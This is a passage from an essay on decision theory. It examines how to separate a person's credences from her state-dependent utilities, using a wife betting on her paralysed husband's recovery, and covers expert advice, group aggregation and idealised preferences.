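In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people which acts they would prefer if the states had probabilities chosen by the observer. Suppose the wife imagines that her husband has a 50% chance of recovery. Both states are then equally likely, so her preferences show how much she values money in each. She is indifferent between getting $1 if he recovers and getting $81 if he doesn't.

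With her actual credences, she is indifferent between $1 if he recovers and $9 if he doesn't. The sum that balances a dollar is proportional to the odds of recovery, so her actual odds must be one-ninth of the even odds she imagined. Odds of one to nine mean she has a 10% credence that he will recover.

This method would also settle the dollar–yen case. An observer could ask the woman to suppose that the three exchange rates are equally likely and then compare receiving a dollar if the rate is 100 yen with receiving one if it is 150. If the dollar has constant value for her, she will be indifferent. If the yen has constant value, she will want $1.50 at 100 yen in exchange for $1 at 150 yen.

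The observer has to assume that the wife can imagine holding the stipulated probability, and that doing so doesn't change how much she would value money in each state. The assumption about value seems mild, because once her husband has recovered, it should hardly matter how likely his recovery once seemed. Imagining the probability may be harder, especially if she has thought for months that he probably won't recover.

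Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a related theorem in 1990 that assumes a person can compare lotteries in different states. If she can rank lotteries over results such as "he recovers and I have $100" and "he remains paralysed and I have $500", von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction puts all these results on one utility scale, and we can then infer her credences from her bets.

Comparing states in this way can also show whether she wants her husband to recover. Her preferences among acts can't show this while his chance of recovery is stipulated to be 50%, but she would show it by saying how much money she would give up to raise that chance to 60%.

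### Acts that influence the state

Jacques Drèze began developing another approach in 1961. Anscombe and Aumann's theory assumes that people don't mind whether a lottery takes place before or after they learn the state. Drèze's theory allows them to prefer an early draw. Karni explains that this preference suggests they think they can influence the state. If a coin flip determines whether the wife will hold a bet on recovery or a bet on continued paralysis, she may want to know the result early because it could affect how hard she tries to help him recover.

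Suppose she could help her husband with daily exercises. She thinks they would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%, and she doesn't mind doing them. She will do them as long as she would be better off if he recovered. An observer could offer to pay her if he remained paralysed, and raise the sum until she no longer cared whether she did the exercises. If this happens at $2 million, then his remaining paralysed with that payment is as good for her as his recovery.

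If the observer now adds $10,000 to her payoff for her husband's recovery, he finds that he must add $810,000 to her payoff for non-recovery to make her indifferent to the exercises again. Each dollar is therefore worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers. Combined with her bets when no exercises are possible, this gives a credence of 10%.

Rescaling cannot produce another explanation here. The new credences would have to add up to 1 both with the exercises, when the original credences are 0.3 and 0.7, and without them, when they are 0.1 and 0.9. Only multiplying each credence by 1 does this, which leaves the credences unchanged. The same reasoning shows that credences are unique for some people who follow maxmin expected utility, although they use the least favourable probabilities, while Drèze's decision-maker uses the most favourable ones she can bring about.

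But the wife may well find the exercises tiring, or enjoy them for their own sake. Her willingness to do them would then reflect this as well as how much she wants him to recover. Karni's theory deals with this by letting people receive information before they act. A person makes a plan that specifies an action and a bet for each possible observation. For example, someone might plan to change their diet and buy more health insurance if a blood test shows high cholesterol.

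Suppose a scan will show the wife whether exercise is likely to help her husband much or only a little. The scan can't change how tiring the exercises are, but it will normally affect her willingness to do them. If a certain bet makes her equally willing whatever the scan shows, the two states must be equally good for her under that bet. Karni calls this a constant-utility bet. If there are enough of these bets, and actions change the probabilities in sufficiently varied ways, a person's choices determine a unique set of credences. Those choices can then show whether equal sums of money have equal utility in every state.

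Karni's method assumes that information changes what people believe but not what they want, and that money can compensate for the difference between states. If no sum could compensate a woman for her husband's paralysis, no constant-utility bet would exist. The method also requires that her actions can affect which state occurs, so it can't reveal whether she thinks her husband carries a particular gene, because nothing she does can change whether he has it.

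An observer who can influence the state needs less evidence if he only wants to know whether a person's reported credence is too high or too low. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, first rewards her for accuracy with chances of winning a prize, then asks her to choose between two coin tosses. In the wife's case, one toss would give her husband a helpful drug and her $100, or give them nothing. The other would provide only the drug or only the $100.

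Each toss offers a 50% chance of the drug and a 50% chance of the money, but one gives her both or neither, while the other gives her exactly one. Suppose a dollar is worth 81 to her if he recovers and 1 if he doesn't, and the drug would raise her credence in his recovery from 10% to 30%. A dollar is then worth 0.3 × 81 + 0.7 = 25 to her on average with the drug and 9 without it, so she will choose the toss for both or neither. That choice shows that she overstated his chance of recovery, but not by how much.

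### Decisions that follow a signal

Jay Lu's 2019 method needs many decisions by the same person, but it doesn't require anyone to influence the state. The observer records how often the person, after receiving private information, makes each choice. Tsakas gives hiring, loan approvals and medical advice as suitable cases.

Suppose a doctor operates only when a scan is positive. The scan is positive for 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, and she operates on 35% of her patients. If her credence that a new patient has the disease is *p*, then

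0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.35,

so *p* is 0.25. Her credence rises to 0.57 after a positive scan and falls to 0.08 after a negative one. Since she operates only in the former case, she must think that leaving the disease untreated is between 0.75 and 12 times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

The calculation assumes that scans are positive as often as the doctor expects, so it might be inaccurate for a new doctor who had misjudged how common the disease was. If the observer doesn't know how reliable the scans are, Lu can still identify the doctor's credences from her choices under two sources of information, one more informative than the other. The method can't measure credences about a single event, such as the husband's recovery, because nobody can observe hundreds of decisions about it.

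### Tsakas's proxy

Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife about something related to her husband's recovery that doesn't matter to her once she knows whether he recovers. Suppose he is in a trial of a new drug without knowing it, and has an equal chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. The wife knows about the trial but not which treatment he received. The observer asks her how likely it is that he received the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he remains paralysed.

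The observer pays her for the accuracy of only one answer, and which one depends on whether her husband recovers. Money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, but that factor applies equally to every payment she could receive for her answer about that case. If her utility for money is linear, as in this example, she does best by reporting both credences accurately.

Suppose she answers 0.25 for recovery and 0.5625 for continued paralysis. Let *q* be her overall credence in recovery while she doesn't know which treatment he received. Her overall credence in the placebo must match the known chance, so

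0.25*q* + 0.5625(1 − *q*) = 0.5,

which gives *q* = 0.2. The observer can now calculate her credence in each combination.

| Treatment | He recovers | He remains paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Drug | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Given the placebo, her credence in recovery is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Since the placebo has no effect, 0.1 is also her credence without the trial. The observer can combine this credence with the price she would pay for insurance to find that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers as if he doesn't.

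Several conditions have to hold. Whatever her husband's state of health, she must not care which treatment he received, so the drug can't have unpleasant side effects. She must believe the placebo leaves his chances unchanged and the draw is fair. She must also think the drug makes a difference, because otherwise both her answers would be 0.5 and any value of *q* would solve the equation. If there are more than two states, the proxy must have at least as many possible results as states.

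If there is no suitable trial, the observer can use a gene that is linked to recovery and that half of all men are known to carry, or construct a proxy. To construct one, Tsakas suggests asking several doctors to predict whether the husband will recover. For each prediction, the observer puts a ball in an urn, green for recovery and red for paralysis. He then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red. He draws a ball, tells the wife its colour, and tells her what share of the balls of that colour represent real predictions. Finally, he asks her how likely the ball is to represent a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. A meaningless ball has the same role as the placebo. She doesn't have to trust the doctors to any particular degree, as long as she thinks their predictions contain some information.

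Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they are studying with a more plausible one about another variable. The wife cares whether her husband recovers, but it is reasonable to assume that she doesn't care what colour of ball was put in an urn based on a doctor's prediction.

The method also avoids the disagreement between the observer who paid in dollars and the one who paid in yen. The observers could ask about a proxy separately for each exchange rate. If a dollar is worth 125 yen, prizes of $1 and 125 yen are equivalent, so both observers would infer the same credences.

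The result can be sensitive to small errors, though. Suppose the wife gives the same two answers but thinks the chance of the placebo is 0.45, perhaps because she suspects that doctors favoured her husband in the draw. Her overall credence in recovery is then 0.36, and her credence given the placebo is 0.25 × 0.36/0.45 = 0.2. An observer who believes the draw was fair will report 0.1, half the correct figure. The weaker she thinks the drug is, the closer her two answers will be, and the more such an error will matter.

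The questions are also difficult, because it is easier to judge how likely someone is to recover after taking a placebo than how likely someone who recovered is to have taken one. Tsakas acknowledges in an earlier version of the paper that people may not update their credences as probability theory requires, and suggests using additional data to correct for this.

The proxy measures how much more the wife values an extra dollar if her husband recovers, but not whether she wants him to recover. In the earlier version, Tsakas says that she prefers the state in which an extra dollar is worth more. This definition of preference is misleading, because a man who would need expensive care if he became paralysed might value an extra dollar more in that state but would still prefer not to be paralysed.

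Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that extend beyond choices. Tsakas's method uses the wife's choices between payments, but it also assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment itself, that the placebo leaves her credence unchanged, and that she believes the stated chance. Her choices can't establish these assumptions, and Tsakas accepts that they need other support, such as common sense. Baccelli's claim therefore holds if a complete solution can't depend on such assumptions.

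### Asking people what they believe

Joyce adds a second ranking to Jeffrey's theory. A person ranks propositions by how likely she thinks they are, as well as by which she would rather learn are true. The likelihood ranking must obey the laws of probability and agree with her preferences where they already reveal relative likelihood, as they do for equally good propositions.

A likelihood ranking makes credences and utilities as unique in Jeffrey's theory as they are in Savage's, because Bolker's transformation changes the relative probability of any two propositions that differ in value, unless *c* is zero. A single exact comparison can therefore be enough. If Eve thinks the journal is as likely to accept her article as to reject it, only the even explanation of her preferences remains, because acceptance is three times as likely as rejection on the optimistic explanation and a third as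 likely on the pessimistic one. If she can say only that acceptance is more likely, that rules out the even and pessimistic explanations but still leaves a range of equivalent pairs.

Likelihood comparisons also help with Savage's acts, but more are needed because no state's probability is fixed in advance. The wife could compare her husband's recovery with tosses of a fair coin. If she thinks recovery is less likely than three heads in a row but more likely than four, her credence is between 6.25% and 12.5%. Even if she says only that recovery is less likely than heads on a single toss, an observer who believes her can reject the figure of 90%.

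She could also simply say "10%", but economists have good reasons to be cautious about such reports. Tsakas mentions research suggesting that people may overstate their party's chances in an election to show support, or protect their self-image by overstating their own abilities. The wife might say 50% to avoid sounding as if she has given up hope. Economists usually pay for accuracy to prevent misreporting, but that would make her answer less accurate, since the quadratic scoring rule rewards her most for saying 90%. A flat fee would at least give her no financial reason to misreport.

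An observer can reduce errors in a person's reports by asking the question in several ways, checking the answers against her plans, or comparing what she says in private with what she says in public. Collecting more bets on her husband's recovery would not narrow down her credence, because each bet would fit both 10% and 90%. A rough report can therefore be more informative about her credence than many carefully observed bets.

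Excluding hypothetical answers would rule out much of the existing evidence about utility. Participants in the trade-off experiments made choices about imaginary operations and sums of money, and Savage's theory requires preferences among acts that nobody could offer. Imagining a different chance of recovery is no stranger than imagining these acts, although people may be bad at it.

The methods also depend on different assumptions, so an observer can check them against one another. The wife's direct report would be wrong if she were hiding her pessimism, and the other two methods would mislead if she couldn't imagine the stipulated probability or distrusted the proxy's draw. If all three gave about 10%, the best explanation would be that her credence is about 10%. This agreement wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that credences and utilities only summarise choices between acts.

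## Whether one pair is the true one, and when it matters

Anyone who thinks that credences and utilities only summarise choices is a conventionalist about the wife's case. In the 10% pair, she thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering and values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't. In the 90% pair, she thinks he has a 90% chance and values a dollar equally either way. A conventionalist thinks these are two ways of recording the same preferences, and that neither is truer than the other.

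Realists hold that credences and desires are states of mind, and that preferences are only evidence of them. Interpretivists hold that the true pair is the one that makes best sense of the person. Others treat probability as a measure of how much she cares about each possible world. Because both pairs predict the same bets, which view is right makes no practical difference as long as the wife only learns from evidence. It does make a difference when someone replaces her credence with a better one.

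### Preferences as the only facts

We can observe which bets the wife chooses, but we can't directly measure her confidence as a percentage. Meacham and Weisberg, who reject conventionalism, list what people hoped to gain by defining belief and desire through representation theorems. The theorems would replace vague everyday talk of confidence with an exact concept, connect that concept to preferences an experimenter can test, and explain how a belief's strength can be a number. If preferences are the only facts, the choice between equivalent pairs is a matter of convention.

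Meacham and Weisberg object that we can represent a thing as something it is not. For example, we could describe a bank machine as a tireless human teller. To say what the wife believes, we therefore also have to claim that the numbers in the theorem are her actual degrees of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this claim is unsupported if it is about psychology and uninteresting if it is a definition.

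As psychology, the claim can't apply directly to real people, because they violate the axioms. It could be an approximation, but prospect theory and similar models approximate people's choices better. The most cautious version is that the numbers would describe a person whose preferences did satisfy the axioms. Experiments have neither supported nor contradicted this, because no such person has been observed. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that a perfect utilitarian would have no bodily desires, when she might instead have them and a will strong enough to overcome them. A perfectly coherent person might likewise have state-dependent utilities, which the standard theorems leave out, or reach her coherent preferences by some rule other than maximizing expected utility.

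We could instead define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem supplies. With money as the constant, the wife's degree of belief in recovery is then 90% by definition. But this number wouldn't explain why her husband's first steps would astonish her. The definition would also make the advice to maximise expected utility empty, because anyone with degrees of belief in this sense already follows it. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man who wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If all his choices match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, then under this definition we can't say that he acted against his own desires.

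A conventionalist might answer that people are only required to choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds nothing to the requirement that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, which was the starting point. They are right, but a conventionalist can accept this, because predicting the wife's bets, or checking them for consistency, doesn't require knowing what she believes.

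The philosopher David Christensen tried to connect belief and preference by a norm instead of a definition. He holds that a person who is more confident of one event than another ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the first. On the 10% pair, the wife breaks this norm whenever she bets on her husband's recovery, but she has a good reason to, because the money would do her more good if he recovered. The norm is plausible only for prizes whose value doesn't depend on the event, so we can't use it to determine which pair is hers.

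### Credences as causes of preference

A realist holds that the wife's credences and desires explain her bets. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* suggests that credences are probably patterns of connection in the brain, which we identify by their usual role in responding to evidence and guiding behaviour. Numbers only represent these credences, so two sets of numbers can describe the same ones. A realist therefore needs a test for when two representations differ only in notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

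The paper proposes a test with two requirements. First, credence and utility must remain separate factors, so that any credence function the theory allows can be paired with any utility function it allows. Second, one fixed rule must translate each credence in one representation into a credence in the other, and another fixed rule must do the same for utilities. Zynda's rescaled credences pass this test.

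The wife's two pairs fail this test. On the 90% pair, winning $50 has a utility of 50 whether or not her husband recovers. On the 10% pair, it has a utility of 4,050 if he recovers and 50 if he doesn't. No fixed rule can turn 50 into both 50 and 4,050. The credences alone would have passed, since a rule could swap 0.1 and 0.9 and leave 0 and 1 unchanged. The two pairs therefore describe different minds that make the same bets.

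A realist can't learn from the test which of these minds is the wife's, and has to find out from her reports, plans and feelings. Suppose a person who is going to recover has an 80% chance of moving a toe this month, and a person who isn't has a 20% chance. On the 10% pair, she expects a movement with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and on the 90% pair with probability 0.74, so a movement should surprise her more on the 10% pair. Her bets on the toe would not reveal which pair is hers, because on both pairs a dollar paid if it moves is worth about 2.8 times as much to her as a dollar paid if it doesn't.

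Realism also doesn't guarantee a single exact pair. Meacham and Weisberg think decision theory took the notions of degrees of belief and utilities from everyday psychology, and they expect that saying precisely what these are will take serious empirical work. The wife's state of mind may clearly differ from 90% confidence without being exactly 10% confidence.

### The pair that makes best sense of her

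Some philosophers think that we can prefer one pair without looking for a hidden quantity behind the preferences. Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", a view that *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* quotes in order to disagree with it. David Lewis based interpretation on more than preferences. In a 1974 paper on radical interpretation, he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. He required the answer to make Karl's behaviour reasonable given his beliefs and desires and, as far as possible, to give Karl the beliefs and desires that someone with his history ought to have.

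The wife has spoken to doctors and has seen months pass without improvement. If the 90% pair were true, she would be remarkably bad at judging this evidence. She would also, oddly, value money the same whether or not her husband recovered, when most people would enjoy it more if they could spend it with a husband who had recovered. On the 10% pair, she has a sensible opinion and an understandable desire, so an interpretivist can say it is the true one. A conventionalist has no such reason to choose it, because the wife's bets fit both pairs.

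The method is less helpful when several pairs make good sense. A credence of 8% fits the wife's bets if a dollar is worth 103.5 times as much to her when her husband recovers, and a credence of 12% fits them if a dollar is worth 66 times as much. There is probably nothing in her history that gives a reason to prefer one pair to the other. An interpretivist should probably say that no single pair is true and that all the pairs in some range are equally good.

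A realist will also object that people are sometimes unreasonable. Suppose the wife has persuaded herself, against all the evidence, that her husband will almost certainly recover, and that she values money equally either way. A charitable interpreter who looked only at her bets and her evidence would get her wrong. Lewis could also consider everything else she does, such as what she says when she is alone with a friend, and his verdict would then rarely differ from the realist's. He and the realist would still disagree about whether the interpreter discovers a fact that was already there or whether the fact consists only in this being the best interpretation.

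### Probability as a measure of caring

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four answers to its title question. The first is that only one possible world is real, and probabilities represent beliefs about which one. The second is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities represent beliefs about which one a person is in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is. The fourth is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much a person cares about what happens in each.

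Dai leans towards the last answer because it is hard to say what probabilities someone should start with. Before she has observed anything, her probabilities should express total ignorance, but any particular set of numbers contains some information. One proposal gives each world the probability that a certain kind of computer would produce it from random input, but someone has to choose the computer, and different choices give different probabilities. It seems arbitrary for the world to favour one choice, and arbitrariness seems less objectionable in a person's values.

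Caring about a world in this sense doesn't mean wanting it to be the actual one. Someone who cares nine times as much about the worlds in which a coin lands heads would rather have a dollar in those worlds than in the others, but she doesn't have to hope the coin lands heads.

A commenter objected that this makes wishful thinking rational. If he can choose which worlds to care about, he might as well care only about those where everything goes his way. The reply was that he doesn't care that way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would presumably not spend all his money on lottery tickets. The commenter called this a good point, but added that wishing had never worked for him, which he took as a sign that one particular, simple world is real. This doesn't quite refute the view, since its defenders can say that caring mostly about simple worlds would lead him to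 the same decisions. But they can't say that someone who cared about different worlds would be making a mistake.

A version of the view from physics leaves less room for choice. In the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. A person who knows this has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, so it isn't obvious what a probability could be. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that a rational person cares about all her future branches and that the probabilities in decision theory measure how much she cares about each. If quantum mechanics gives one branch a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, she should value a dollar in the first branch as much as nine dollars in the second.

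The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that a rational person must use these weights. Their proof assumes that she doesn't mind how an experimenter measures a given quantity, as long as the rewards for each result stay the same. Greaves thinks this assumption loses much of its appeal once there is no uncertainty, and prefers to accept the weights as a basic principle of rational action. On Greaves's view, anyone whose caring didn't match the weights would be irrational, whereas Dai allows people to care as they like.

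On Dai's version, the question of which of the wife's two pairs is the true one largely disappears. Under both, a dollar in the worlds where her husband recovers matters nine times as much to her as a dollar in the others. One pair gives that ratio as 0.1 × 81 to 0.9 × 1, and the other as 0.9 to 0.1. If probability is itself a kind of caring, there seems to be little point in asking how much of that ratio is probability and how much is value.

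### Learning from evidence

The wife's two pairs also remain equivalent when she learns something. Let *L*(*s*) be the probability of the evidence *e* in state *s*, and suppose that both pairs use the same *L*. Updating turns *P*(*s*) into *P*(*s*)*L*(*s*)/*P*(*e*), where *P*(*e*) is the overall probability of the evidence, and does the same to *Q*. Because the rescaling formula makes *Q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *x*) equal to *P*(*s*)*U*(*s*, *x*), an act *f* has the updated value

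Σ [*Q*(*s*)*L*(*s*)/*Q*(*e*)] · *V*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) = [*P*(*e*)/*Q*(*e*)] · Σ [*P*(*s*)*L*(*s*)/*P*(*e*)] · *U*(*s*, *f*(*s*)).

The factor *P*(*e*)/*Q*(*e*) is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of acts is the same on both sides.

Suppose her husband does move a toe, which is four times as likely if he is going to recover than if he isn't. Her odds that he will recover rise from 1 : 9 to 4 : 9 (a credence of about 31%) on the 10% pair, and from 9 : 1 to 36 : 1 (about 97%) on the 90% pair. On either pair, a dollar if he recovers is now worth 36 times as much to her as a dollar if he doesn't, so the most she will pay for the $100,000 insurance policy falls from $10,000 to about $2,700.

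The condition that the pairs use the same *L* matters because two people can disagree about what a moving toe shows. But if the states are complete possible worlds, as they are for Dai, each world settles whether the toe moves, so *L* is 1 or 0 in every world and people can't disagree about it. If a person has two equivalent pairs over complete worlds to start from, and changes her credences only by ruling worlds out, she will always make the same choices whichever she starts with. For her, the conventionalist is right that the choice of pair never affects what she should do.

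### Replacing her credence with an expert's

Suppose a neurologist who knows far more than the wife puts her husband's chance of recovery at 5%. An adviser wants to serve the wife's values while using the best available opinion, so he keeps her utilities and replaces her credence with the neurologist's.

| Pair the adviser starts from | Value of a dollar if he recovers | Value of a dollar if he doesn't | Most she should pay for the policy |
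|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pair | 0.05 × 81 = 4.05 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | $19,000 |
| 90% pair | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | $95,000 |

If the adviser starts from the 10% pair, he will tell her to keep betting on recovery, but if he starts from the 90% pair, he will tell her to bet against it. If an insurer offers the policy for $50,000, he will tell her to refuse it in one case and buy it in the other. The pairs agreed about every bet until he changed the credence, and these results follow from their definitions by multiplication alone.

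Anyone who combines a person's utilities with better beliefs must therefore know which pair of credences and utilities is hers. Doctors do this when they combine a patient's values with their own view of the prognosis, and so do trustees who invest for someone else. Kőszegi and Rabin's method of correcting people's mistaken beliefs also requires knowing the right pair. All of them rely on the realist's idea that credence and utility are separate, so that one can change while the other stays the same. Someone who regards the pair as a single record of the person's preferences has no reason to expect the utilities to mean anything when combined with different credences.

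Jeffrey's theory has the same problem, although it allows much less freedom. Suppose a reliable source tells Eve that her article is as likely to be accepted as rejected. On all three explanations of her preferences, the news that the journal has reached a final decision is then worth 0.5. A request for revision is worth 0.25 on the pessimistic explanation and 0.75 on the optimistic one. An adviser who starts from the pessimistic explanation will say a final decision would be better news than a request for revision, and one who starts from the optimistic explanation will say the opposite.

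The adviser can sometimes avoid the problem by passing on the neurologist's evidence instead of her conclusion. Evidence that would lower the wife's credence in recovery from 10% to 5% multiplies her odds on it by 9/19. On the 90% pair, the same evidence lowers her credence only to about 81%. On either pair, she then values a dollar if he recovers about 4.3 times as much as a dollar if he doesn't, so she should keep betting on recovery. To lower her credence from 90% to 5%, the evidence would have to be 171 times as likely if he stays paralysed as if he recovers. An adviser who gives her the 5% figure therefore has to know whether he is slightly correcting the 10% pair or overturning the 90% pair.

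Someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of caring should likewise recommend passing on evidence. On Dai's view, the neurologist's 5% partly reflects how much she herself cares about different worlds, and the wife has no reason to adopt that part. But this is hard to believe about a medical prognosis, because neurologists base such figures on what happened to other patients, and the wife would ordinarily take the figure as information about her husband.

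A conventionalist can try to answer the adviser's question from preferences alone. Using Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method of stipulated probabilities, the conventionalist would ask the wife how she would bet if her credence were 5%. If she says she would still bet on recovery, that rules out the 90% pair.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin sees a difficulty with this, since preferences based on a credence that isn't hers might make no sense to a person. He also reports Drèze's complaint that the method relies on what people say, which Drèze considered unreliable in principle. A conventionalist who shares these doubts can stay consistent only if he stops advising people on the basis of beliefs they don't hold. If he accepts the hypothetical preferences instead, he can keep giving such advice, but he can no longer say that the choice between the wife's two pairs is merely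 a convention.

### Groups whose members disagree

A group that wants to act on its members' beliefs and values has to combine them, and the result can depend on which pair we attribute to each member. Mongin imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank several designs for a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities, so he has only their preferences to work with. He wants his own ranking to follow theirs wherever they all agree, and to maximise expected utility with a single credence function and state-independent utilities, as each of theirs does.

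Adding up two people's expected utilities can produce a ranking that no single credence function with state-independent utilities can reproduce. Suppose Carla and Dan are planning an outing. Carla thinks rain is 80% likely and prefers the museum to the beach in any weather. Dan thinks rain is 20% likely and prefers the beach in any weather. Each gives their favourite a utility of 1 and the alternative 0. When they add up their expected utilities, visiting the museum in rain contributes 0.8 and visiting the beach in rain contributes 0.2. In dry weather, these numbers are reversed. Together they therefore prefer the museum if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, although the weather changes neither person's preference. This happens because each person's tastes count for more in the weather they expect.

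Unequal weights would solve the problem in this example. If Carla's utilities count five times as much as Dan's, they jointly prefer the museum in any weather, as one person with Carla's tastes and a credence of 0.95 in rain would. But this works only because there are just two destinations, which makes Dan's tastes exactly the reverse of Carla's. If they could also visit a castle, to which each gives a utility of 0.8, no weights would work unless either Carla's or Dan's utilities had zero weight.

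Mongin proved the general result in Savage's framework in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), and in Anscombe and Aumann's framework in his paper on experts. When two people have different credences, and neither's utilities are a rescaled or reversed version of the other's, a joint ranking that meets the insurer's conditions must match one person's ranking exactly. If the joint ranking must also side with whoever has a preference when the other is indifferent, no joint ranking meets all the conditions.

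Later work shows that vaguer beliefs don't remove the difficulty. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows each person to consider many credence functions, some more plausible than others, and to leave some options unranked. A planner who follows every unanimous preference must still ignore somebody unless there is at least one credence function that everyone considers most plausible. People with almost the same opinions can fail this condition. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also requires that the group never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does. The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if all its members share a single credence function.

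Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reject the requirement that produces these results. In their example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death, and either could still back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to dying. Both prefer to fight because each is confident that he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is what Mongin called spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse it. They ask society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's credences must then be a weighted combination of its members' credences, and its utilities a weighted combination of its members' utilities. They welcome this partly because a government could otherwise use the impossibility results as an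 excuse for ignoring minorities.

This response is sensible, but it requires us to know what people believe. If each man is 90% sure of winning, and assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to dying, the duel's expected utility for him is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. It is also 0.4 for a man who gives himself an even chance and assigns 1.8 to winning and −1 to dying.

| Explanation of both men | Credence that he will win | Utility of winning | Utility of dying | Sum of their utilities if they fight |
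|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Reckless | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.8 |

If the duelists are confident of winning, the sum of their utilities is lower if they fight than if they don't, whoever wins. If they are reckless, fighting is better, and they agree about the odds, so their unanimity isn't spurious. An observer could distinguish the two explanations by offering each man a coin toss between winning and dying, since only a reckless man would accept. This test assumes that his utilities don't depend on who would win the duel.

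No coin toss can do this for the wife. Suppose a neighbour is 90% sure that her husband will recover and values money equally either way. He and the wife will agree about every bet. If the 90% pair is her true one, they agree because they share the same beliefs and value money in the same way. If the 10% pair is, they have opposite opinions about her husband and different uses for the money, and their agreement is as spurious as the duellists'. Someone who follows Gilboa and colleagues has to decide which pair is true before relying on the agreement.

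The choice of pair also matters if a group averages its members' credences and utilities. Suppose the wife and her husband's brother must place a joint bet. The brother thinks recovery is 5% likely, and a dollar has utility 1 for him either way. We multiply the utilities in the wife's 90% pair by 9 so that every bet has the same expected utility for her on both pairs, and she has the same influence whichever pair we use.

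| Pair attributed to the wife | Average credence in recovery | Average value of a dollar: he recovers, he doesn't | Bet on recovery | Bet against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pair | 0.075 | 41, 1 | 3.08 | 0.93 |
| 90% pair | 0.475 | 5, 5 | 2.38 | 2.63 |

They should bet on recovery if the 10% pair is hers and against it if the 90% pair is, even though her preferences are the same in both rows.

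The wife and the brother can avoid the question by adding up their expected utilities, as Carla and Dan did. A dollar on recovery is then worth 8.1 + 0.05 = 8.15, and a dollar against it is worth 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85, whichever pair is the wife's. Mongin points out that such a ranking always exists and respects unanimous preferences, provided that the group's utilities may depend on the state. But he doesn't regard this as a real solution, because the sums no longer determine what the group believes. The wife and the brother would know how to bet, but they couldn't give a doctor their joint probability that her husband will recover.

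## What an idealised, coherent person would have to supply

Advisers often ask what someone would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers and economists have described such improved versions of a person in several ways, but knowledge and consistency alone do not give any of them a single utility function. Even if the wife of the paralysed man had read every study of his disease and removed every inconsistency from her preferences, more than one pair of credences and utilities could still fit her.

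### Better-informed versions of a person

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) explains the appeal of idealisation with the example of a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from his glass once he learns that it contains poison. His new desire seems better than his old one, and the information seems to be the reason.

John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in the person's behaviour and may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to count only true preferences, and to exclude antisocial ones, such as those based on envy or malice.

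In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Someone who wants to be a lawyer only because he thinks his father would be proud might lose the desire once he fully took in that his father didn't care.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, even if he had no wish to drink clear fluids himself, would want the actual Lonnie to want them.

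In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an idealised version of what humanity wants as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. In his simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

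Yudkowsky uses "coherent" in his title to mean strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, not one person's conformity to the coherence axioms. Neither implies the other, since two people who satisfy every axiom may want opposite things, and two people with cyclical preferences may both want to avoid a war. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's wishes cohered, so it would not need a complete utility function for anyone.

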